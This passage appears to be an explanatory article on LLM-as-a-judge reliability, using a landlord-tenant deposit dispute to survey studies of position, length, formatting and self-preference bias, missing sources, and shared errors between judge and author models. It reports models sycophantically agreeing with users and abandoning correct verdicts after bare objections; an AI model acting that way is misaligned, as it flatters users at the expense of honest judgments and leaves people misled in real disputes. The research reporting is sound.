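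When answers came from a speaker, GPT-4o mini accepted true ones more often (75.1% against 60.2%) but rejected false ones less often (67.3% against 80.3%). Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B changed in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more critical, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 71.2%, so that figure alone would have hidden the shift.

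Wording may explain part of the shift. The statements took the form "The correct answer to [question] is [answer]", which a strict reader could reject if the answer was true but incomplete, whereas the speaker only gave an answer. Still, the effect suggests a problem with asking about each person in turn. A judge that tends to say yes about speakers could agree in one chat that the landlord is right and in another that the tenant is.

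### When someone objects to the verdict

The person who loses can also reply to the judge, which makes the third chat another conversation with a user who objects. Rabbani and colleagues followed each correct judgment with "The previous answer is incorrect" and a request to reevaluate. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 25.4% on correct speakers and from 67.3% to 24.8% on incorrect speakers. The test is severe because the models had only two options and could comply only by switching. But the message contained no argument, and a landlord who lost would presumably give one.

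Models are more likely to agree with a user who keeps objecting. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a simulated user argued directly with 13 models, and the share of verdicts that matched the user's view rose from 22% to 71% over successive turns. A verdict given after several rounds of complaint is therefore less reliable than the first one, unless the complaints contained new facts.

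### Removing the cues

The experiments suggest a procedure for the two analyses:

1. Open a new chat with memory turned off, and leave out both original conversations.
2. Replace "you", "your landlord" and similar phrases in the analyses with "the tenant" and "the landlord", and remove names and greetings.
3. Label the texts with random letters, such as K and R, so that neither is "mine" or "the first opinion".
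4. Ask about the claim: "How much of the deposit can the landlord deduct? Either text may be wrong."
5. Repeat the request in another new chat with the texts in the opposite order.
6. Don't argue with the verdict, and don't take it back to a chat that knows who the user is.

The new chat is essential because removing information from a model's view can work when asking the model to disregard it doesn't. In a related experiment on decisions about people, such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 a description that included the person's race and gender, followed by a version without them, and asked it to consider only the second. This instruction moved its answers further from those of a model that had never seen the details.

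The order of the claims needs a separate check because it can add to the effect of who made them. In the bets, Gemini picked a wrong user as the winner 13% of the time when the user's claim came first and 24% when it came last.

An experiment by Christian and Mazor also supports taking the blind verdict as final, which avoids a second round of bias. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", obtained a verdict from a fresh copy of the model, and gave that verdict to a copy whose prompt identified the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't.

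People should also check the edited texts. In the experiment on race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the redacted prompts it wrote, depending on the instruction. Qwen did so in at least 65%.

A model of how labels work helps to show what their removal can achieve. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of a model answer a question, read one other copy's answer and then answer again. When the two answers differ, let C be the probability that a copy adopts the other's answer and O the probability that it keeps its own. They model the gap as

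C − O = [ (a_other − a_own) + (w_other − w_own) ] / A

Here, a is the weight each answer gets from the copy's existing beliefs, w is the extra weight an answer gets from its label, and A is the total weight over all possible answers. Without labels, the copy has no basis for treating the two sources differently, so the w terms cancel and only the difference in belief remains. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, a dataset Kim and Khashabi also used, removing the labels reduced the gap from 0.608 to 0.024.

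That result shows that the labels had been driving the choice, but not that the new choices were better. Both answers came from copies of the same model, so without labels neither should win more often on average, whether or not the copies pick the correct one. Removing the labels also leaves the belief term in place, so it won't correct what the judge already gets wrong. Christian and Mazor's disputes had no correct answers either, so none of these experiments tests whether the full procedure makes a judge more accurate on framed pairs.

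### What remains in the wording

Blinding hides which party is the user, but each analysis's conclusion still shows which party it was written for. The landlord's text, for example, concludes that he can keep the money. The roles can't be hidden either, because the law treats landlords and tenants differently, so any general bias toward one group would remain.

Removing the first person from a prompt doesn't ensure a balanced answer either. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared first-person and third-person descriptions of ambiguous social situations. Models adopted the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. In 63 of the 72 answers, the models used words like "maybe" or "possibly" but organized the whole answer around one interpretation. A judge that treats such words as a sign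 of balance would miss the slant.

In legal analyses, the framing is often in the premises. If the landlord's analysis assumes that the scuffs are damage, replacing every "you" with "the landlord" won't remove that assumption. *DLawBench* tests for memos that cover the client's facts well but don't correct the client's disputed beliefs to fit the court record. It can detect this because it has a record to compare with, while a judge in a third chat has only the two analyses.

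## How order, length and style move the verdict

Even after every sign of the user is removed, one analysis comes first, one is usually longer, and one may have headings and bold type while the other is plain prose. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that model judges often agree with people, but are also influenced by the order of the texts (position bias) and their length (verbosity bias), and favor their own writing (self-preference). Panickssery and colleagues (2024) then studied self-preference in news summaries and linked it to a model's ability to recognize its own writing.

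Recent estimates of these biases range from almost nothing to very large, sometimes for the same model.

### Position bias

The usual check for order effects is the swap test, in which the judge compares the same two answers in both orders. If it picks whichever analysis comes first, the landlord's or the tenant's, the order determined the verdict. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

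*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Every summary was about a tenth of its article's length, so length could hardly affect the verdicts. Flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favored position was the one next to the article. Pasting the facts of the deposit dispute above or below the two analyses may therefore favor one of them.

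Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much less position bias in most of their 21 judges. They used MT-Bench, a set of answers to general requests that human experts have compared, and measured position bias over both orders as

|P(first text wins) − 0.5|

The result ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and 12 of the 21 judges scored below 0.05.

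Part of the contrast comes from how position bias is measured. If a judge favors the first text in some pairs and the second in others, the two cancel in this formula, but both add to the flip rate. When the article came last, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first summary both times in 11.3% of pairs and the second both times in 12.3%. Its flip rate was therefore about 24%, but the formula would give a position bias of only 0.005. Even when every flip goes the same way, the formula gives half the flip rate.

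The effect of order also depends on the task. The Guardian summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see a difference in quality. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 16 judges, and the median rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, flipped less on JudgeBench.

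A judge that looks neutral on one task can be heavily biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different set of summaries, order affected the model's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second text in both orders for 794 of those pairs and the first text in both orders for one.

Some verdicts flip at random, even when the answers stay in the same order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges several times on the same pairs in the same order, and their verdicts varied on about 21% and 7.5% of items. A careful swap test therefore also repeats the comparison without swapping the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) ran this control on 100 pairs with four small judges. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

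Scoring each text alone avoids order effects, but it can produce a different winner than comparing the texts directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's single scores and pairwise verdicts conflicted in 23% of comparisons, partly because single scores are coarse.

### Verbosity bias and formatting

A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more of the question, so researchers have to separate length from content to measure verbosity bias. Some methods do this better than others.

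The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner, but 57% after Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths. The original gap between winner and loser averaged 13 to 14 words, which is enough for an extra fact, so some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been fair.

The same problem affects *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and each model ranked all eight answers to every question. Answers that were twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the author and the order. But the judges also had to score completeness, and longer answers may in fact be more complete.

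Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, isolated length more directly by using 50 pairs in which a model had expanded one answer without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Norman and colleagues instead correlated the difference in length with the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. Five judges appear in both studies.

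| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict, ordinary pairs | Preference for the longer text, same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Three of these five judges clearly preferred the longer text when little else differed, even though all 21 correlations were below 0.011. The correlation can miss such a preference because ordinary answers differ in many ways at once and it doesn't hold quality constant. The difference between model families is also less settled than it appears in the table. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a margin of six pairs, and it became +0.06 when the prompt required step-by-step analysis.

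The judge may be responding to an authoritative tone rather than to length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which GPT-4o-mini always preferred answers with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to equally good answers without them, though it marked answers down when the padding was obvious. A sentence that doesn't mention scuffs, such as "It is well established that tenants must return a flat in good condition", could therefore help the landlord's analysis.

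Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. When the same content was offered in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullets and bold type, the preference for markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People may find markdown easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), most of the judges tested favored English answers over answers in other languages, which could hurt a tenant who consulted the chatbot in Spanish.

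Stronger judges still respond to signs of care that have little to do with being right. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs plans for machine learning experiments with copies containing one planted flaw. The flaw usually changes about 2% of the text, and the paper excludes pairs that a panel of models found easy. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 picked the sound plan in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs. When judges chose the flawed plan, they often praised it for being more specific, more transparent or closer to common practice. One judge noticed that a plan leaked information into the experiment but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. Similarly, a judge could credit the landlord's analysis for openly stating a wrong assumption.

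### Self-preference

To measure self-preference, Ansari and colleagues took the average place that the seven other models gave an answer and subtracted the place that its own author gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges ranked the answers without the authors' names, and adding the names reduced the effect slightly, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text.

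Simpler measures of self-preference can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also tended to rank them first. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones but scored them 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a five-point scale, which can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly.

A disagreement with other judges doesn't show which of them is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer when a rival's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, it was having trouble with the question rather than favoring itself. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout had a 35% chance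 of choosing its own losing answers, only 6.5 percentage points higher than its chance of choosing other models' losing answers.

Across repeats of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The judges in those repeats were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Ansari and colleagues tested newer models without this control, so the 1.22 places they reported may partly reflect ordinary difficulty in judging.

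The remaining self-preference seems to depend on recognition. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference was stronger when judges recognized their own text, and that some persisted even among the texts a judge found most predictable. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of prose. Self-preference vanished when the judge didn't know who had made the selections. Adding labels raised the scores of selections marked as the judge's own and lowered the scores of the others, even when the labels were false.

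### How a wrong verdict passes the swap test

Xu and colleagues describe a judge with a model that adds quality and bias together. It gives the log-odds that the first text wins, meaning the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = (θ₁ − θ₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ

Here, θ is a text's quality, x is its length or elaboration, c is the judge's preference for length, and κ is the advantage of coming first. The judge favors the first text when the total is positive and the second when it is negative.

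Suppose the landlord's analysis is longer and slightly worse than the tenant's. In this invented example, the landlord's text gets −0.3 for quality and +0.8 for length, and whichever text comes first gets +0.4.

| Order | Log-odds for the first text | Chance that the landlord's text wins |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's first | −0.3 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Tenant's first | 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.52 |

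If the judge always gives the more likely verdict, it picks the landlord's text in both orders, so it passes the swap test even though it is wrong. Without the length bias, the same judge would pick whichever text came first, and the swap test would reveal its order bias.

A judge whose verdicts vary at random with these probabilities would flip on about half of such pairs. It would pick the landlord's text both times in 37% of pairs and the tenant's both times in 14%, so nearly three quarters of its consistent verdicts would be wrong.

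Real judges also make consistent mistakes. Shaik and colleagues tested four small judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs. When a judge's verdict stayed the same after the two answers were swapped, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict flipped, the one given in the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. So there is good reason to discard a verdict that flips, but only weak reason to accept one because it stayed the same.

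A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped is better evidence of a correct judgment if the judge is strong and the texts look alike. The results of Ebadian and colleagues imply that Fable 5 and Opus 5 changed their verdict with the order on roughly one pair in six, and were wrong in both orders on only about one in twenty. But the two plans in each pair were nearly identical in length and style, so the judges' preferences about either could have little effect. Answers shaped by opposite framings usually differ much more in both.

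Low surface bias doesn't ensure correct verdicts either. In the study by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013 and a length correlation of 0.0046. On JudgeBench, its agreement with the correct verdicts was just 0.372 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This kappa (κ), which is unrelated to the position term above, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 had similarly small biases, 0.004 and 0.0032, but a kappa of 0.875. The full GPT-5.4 had a position bias of 0.083, larger than its mini version's, and still reached a kappa of 0.606. These biases were measured on MT-Bench, so they could be larger on JudgeBench's harder pairs.

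A judge can give the same verdict on repeated runs and still be biased by answer order. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency across repeated runs in the study, at 0.992, but it also had the largest position bias and a kappa of only 0.289.

### Remedies that help on one task and hurt on another

Soumik compared remedies on two benchmarks from April to June 2025. MT-Bench measures agreement with human preferences. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that has superficially attractive features, so it is closer to the case of a polished but wrong analysis.

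In the swap remedy, the judge gives a verdict in each order, and the result is a tie if the two disagree. In the step-by-step remedy, the judge writes an analysis before giving a verdict. The combined remedy adds five scoring criteria to the step-by-step analysis and uses both orders, with the same rule for ties. The table shows the change in agreement with the reference verdicts, in percentage points.

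| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: steps | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: steps | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

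The combined remedy worked best for three judges on MT-Bench, but it lowered Llama's agreement by 13 points on LLMBar. Step-by-step analysis never lowered agreement, and it was the best of the three remedies for every judge on LLMBar. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Swapping the order lowered scores on LLMBar because contradictory verdicts count as ties, and a tie is always wrong there, since every pair has a better answer. On MT-Bench a tie could be the right verdict, as human readers had called 24% of the pairs ties. Without the swap, a judge whose verdict depends on the order still gets some LLMBar pairs right by luck. The landlord and the tenant would lose little by giving up those lucky verdicts, since they need to know when the order decides the outcome.

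A remedy that reduces one bias can increase another. Step-by-step analysis cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60, but it moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. None of the remedies reduced the preference for length in all the judges.

Letting the judge call the texts equal has similar problems. In experiments by Zarei and colleagues, adding this option alone increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first, even though the model almost never chose the option.

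The option worked better when the judge compared the summaries on separate criteria and first wrote an analysis of each one. Adding both the option and the analysis to judging by criteria cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But this was largely because the judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. The study had no human verdicts to check against, so it can't show whether the judges became more accurate, and a verdict of "equal" wouldn't help the landlord decide how much to return.

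### What more comparisons cannot reveal

Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone, even many of them, aren't enough to estimate a judge's length bias and subtract it when each text has its own unknown quality and a fixed length.

In the deposit example, the log-odds for the first text were 0.9 in one order and −0.1 in the other. Half their sum, 0.4, is the advantage of coming first. Half their difference, 0.5, is the net effect of everything else in favor of the landlord's text. That 0.5 could be a quality deficit of 0.3 plus a length bonus of 0.8, or a quality advantage of 0.5 with no length bias. Both would produce the same verdicts. Adding other texts doesn't help, because any increase in the estimated length bonus can be offset by lowering the estimated quality of the longer texts. In tests with real judges, 26 times as many comparisons provided no additional information about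 the split between quality and length.

A statistical correction for length rests on an assumption, typically that longer texts are no better or worse on average. On one part of LLMBar, where length was misleading, a correction fitted with human verdicts raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%. In a set of human-scored summaries, longer ones tended to be better, and correcting for length without using those scores lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

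A small set of trusted verdicts can show whether a correction helps. Xu and colleagues applied a correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. In 6,000 trials for each set size, using ten or more trusted verdicts never led them to apply a correction when length reflected real quality.

Another solution is to write the same content at two lengths. The two versions are then equal in quality, so any preference left after swapping their order is a preference for length. The tenant could have a model write a short and a long version of her analysis with the same claims, then see whether the judge favors the long one. A single pair gives only a rough indication, but it tests the judge she plans to use.

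### When one model wrote both analyses

The landlord and the tenant used the same chatbot. If the judge runs on that model too, it compares two of its own texts, and self-preference may cancel. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relies on this principle. GPT-5.1 wrote and judged all the answers in that study, so a general preference for its own writing couldn't favor either side. In the log-odds model, both texts get the same bonus, so it drops out of the difference. The bonus might not cancel if the landlord had used ChatGPT, the tenant had used Claude and one of those models then judged the pair.

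The cancellation is exact only if both texts are equally familiar to the judge. Opposite framings could make one text more familiar than the other, for example if it sounds more like the answer the judge would give to a neutral question. The study with GPT-5.1 compared document retrieval methods, so it doesn't test this.

Length and formatting can bias the verdict even when the same chatbot wrote both answers. Suppose the landlord sends a long account of the repainting with a list of costs, and the chatbot replies with headings, a table and six paragraphs. The tenant sends two lines and gets two paragraphs back. A judge biased toward elaborate answers would favor the landlord partly because he typed more. The swap test wouldn't reveal this bias, because the judge would favor him in either order.

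The two of them can reduce this advantage by giving both analyses the same format and a similar length before judging. Asking a model for a word count is often not enough. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target length, depending on the model. The researchers used a program to count the words and sent drafts back until the length was right, but they warn that repeated revision can change the content. If the shortened analysis no longer mentions that the tenant lived there for three years, the judge loses a fact that matters more than the formatting. Equal length also can't correct a mistake that the judge shares with the model that wrote both analyses.

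## What the judge is shown and what it already knows

A judge needs information from outside the two analyses to catch a mistake they share. Unless it can search or run code, that information must come from the rest of its prompt or from its training. In the deposit case, the prompt could include the lease, and the model might already know how the law treats scuffed paint.

### What a judge misses without the source

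In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judges the same texts with and without the material behind them. In one test, three judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims was supported by a document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claims, and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the documents.

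Using a better model hardly helped. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The worst judge with the documents still did much better than the best one without them. Three judges are too few to rule out that some model could make up the difference with knowledge from training, but that knowledge would not include a private lease that was not in the training data.

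A judge that sees only an answer can miss an error in it. In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost. A judge that saw only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in the first one.

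A missing source can also cause false alarms. When a judge checked sentences from news summaries without seeing the article, it flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, but also fewer of the incorrect ones (84%).

The judge needed only a small part of the source, but it had to be the right source. In a test on 166 answers, it found 91% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and 93% when given the full source. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question. It found 61% of the real errors with no source, 92% with the right source, and 76% with the wrong one. The judge probably found more errors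 with the wrong source than with none because it was flagging more of everything.

These detection rates are less certain than the result on the 1,100 claims, because a small model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a related set of answers, a stricter rule based on quoted text showed no gain from the source.

### What a framed pair leaves out

Someone who pastes two analyses into a third chat usually leaves out the original documents and the users' prompts. Suppose the landlord's analysis says the lease requires the tenant to repaint. The judge can't tell whether that clause exists without seeing the lease. The tenant's analysis helps only if it discusses the lease, and the chatbot may never have seen the lease in either conversation.

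Without the prompts, the judge also can't tell what the users reported from what the chatbot added. If the chatbot wrote in its analysis that the walls "needed professional repair", the landlord may have said so, or the chatbot may have inferred it from his remark about repainting. But pasting in the prompts would bring back the framing that blinding removes. A better option is to give the judge the lease, the move-in inventory, the photos, the repainting bill and a list of each person's factual claims, written in the third person.

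The relevant clauses might be enough, but someone has to choose them, and the landlord may leave out the one that hurts his case. The results with the wrong source also suggest that attaching another state's deposit law could be worse than attaching nothing.

Revising an answer to address criticism from a judge that lacks key material can make the answer worse. In another test, the judge saw the user's request but not separate requirements such as length and format. The share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points when models revised their answers using the judge's feedback, but rose by about 6 points when they were simply told to revise. The tenant should therefore be careful about rewriting a demand letter to satisfy a judge that hasn't read the lease.

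### Grading a question the judge cannot answer

If the prompt contains neither a source nor a correct answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model this as solving the problem again and checking whether the two answers match. They measure how well the judge separates right from wrong answers by

AUC = ½(1 + c − ρ)

AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is correct, and ρ the chance that its own answer matches a wrong answer it is grading. If c is 0.6 and ρ is 0, the AUC is 0.8. If ρ rises to 0.4, the AUC falls to 0.6, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

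Chen and colleagues found that judges gave useful scores on factual and graduate-level science questions but did no better than chance on research mathematics, where they could hardly solve the problems themselves. A high benchmark score can overstate a judge's ability, partly because the model may have memorized the benchmark's answers.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reported that a judge told to solve the problem first often still repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading. The paper proposed getting the judge's own answer in a separate prompt, then including it as a reference in the grading prompt. For a framed pair, that reference would be the neutral answer.

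A good reference helps the judge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), one method of comparing answers with a reference was 77.7% accurate, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt without a reference. Weaker judges improved the most. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answers to questions about statutes agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge had usually rejected an answer that the raters accepted.

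Long legal texts seem harder to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models take the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal, which includes writing a judgment. All the models failed the written part, and the grades from model judges often differed from the official examiners' grades. The landlord's and tenant's analyses are more like those judgments than like short answers about a statute.

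A reference can also make the verdict worse. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately false solution sometimes gave correct student answers almost no marks because they differed from it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the opposite problem, where judges rely on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference. If the model has wrongly learned that tenants must pay for every scuff, using its neutral answer as the reference would probably strengthen that mistake.

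A reference can also help or hurt the judge, depending on the question. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge the correct answer to questions that have only one raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. But when the judge already had a news article, adding a correct reference summary lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged accurate sentences that the summary left out. A reference is therefore safer for "How much can the landlord deduct?" than for "Is this a fair account of the dispute?"

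### Finding the error and still scoring too high

Even when a judge finds the key error, it may not give the error enough weight. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models graded 224 exam answers by high-school students, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Between 26% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) and 49% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of a model's grades were at least two points off. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, none of the grades differed from the original by two points or more.

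In one answer, a student simplified an expression to 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a "Major Error" but gave credit for most of the work that depended on it, awarding 11 out of 14 points, while the expert gave 2. In another case, Gemini identified an incomplete proof and a missing term in a sum, but awarded 10 points where the expert gave 5. Instructing Gemini to verify the work before scoring increased the share of grades that differed from the expert's by at least two points, from 29% to 35%.

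Experts don't always agree on how many points to deduct for an error, though. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that omitted the section of law one examiner considered decisive. That examiner gave the answer 1 point, and the other two gave it 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the omission and gave it 5.5. Mao and colleagues also found that judges graded model-written solutions more accurately than students' work, so the problem may be less common with framed answers, which are also model-written.

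In the deposit case, a judge might notice that the landlord's analysis has the wrong deadline and still call it "largely sound", even if the correct deadline means he can't deduct anything. Asking the judge how much the landlord can deduct, instead of asking for a score, should show whether it took the deadline into account.

### Models often make the same mistakes

If a judge makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the analyses, its approval means much less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

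Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges read free-form answers without a key. They measured similarity with CAPA, a variant of kappa that defines chance agreement as the level two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and doesn't count two models as agreeing when they make different mistakes.

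Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade answers from 39 models. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

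The same problem appears in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with

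effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation]

For these three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. For a panel of ten open-weight judges (five models with two prompts each), it was about 3.5. So if all three frontier models favor the tenant, that is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

Adding smaller models made the errors more independent but did not always make the verdicts more accurate. A majority vote of the three frontier models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

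Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and "decision models", which are cheaper and faster, make correlated errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges can't remove an error they all make.

### A worked example with shared errors

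Suppose one model writes both analyses in each of 100 invented deposit disputes, and both rely on the same legal premise, such as that a landlord can charge for repainting after three years. The premise is true in 80 disputes and false in 20. Two judges check it from their own knowledge, and each is right 80% of the time. One judge's errors are independent of those made by the model that wrote the analyses, while the other judge usually makes the same errors as that model.

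| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True premises accepted | 64 | 76 |
| True premises rejected | 16 | 4 |
| False premises accepted | 4 | 16 |
| False premises rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The two judges are equally accurate overall, but the one with shared errors accepts four times as many false premises (16 versus 4). Of the 68 premises the independent judge accepts, 64 (94%) are true. The judge with shared errors accepts 92, of which 76 (83%) are true, barely above the 80% of all premises that are true.

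Chen and colleagues' formula shows the same difference if c is the share of true premises the judge accepts and ρ is the share of false premises it accepts. The AUC is 0.8 for the independent judge and about 0.58 for the other judge. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, so a test has to measure cases where the author was wrong separately.

A judge that shares errors with the analyses could easily be the same model that wrote them. Swapping the order of the analyses wouldn't reveal a false premise that appears in both. The judge might even take the agreement as a sign that the premise is true, since a landlord and a tenant who want opposite results both seem to accept it. But the chatbot supplied the premise to both of them, and they may never have considered it.

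### When judging is easier than answering

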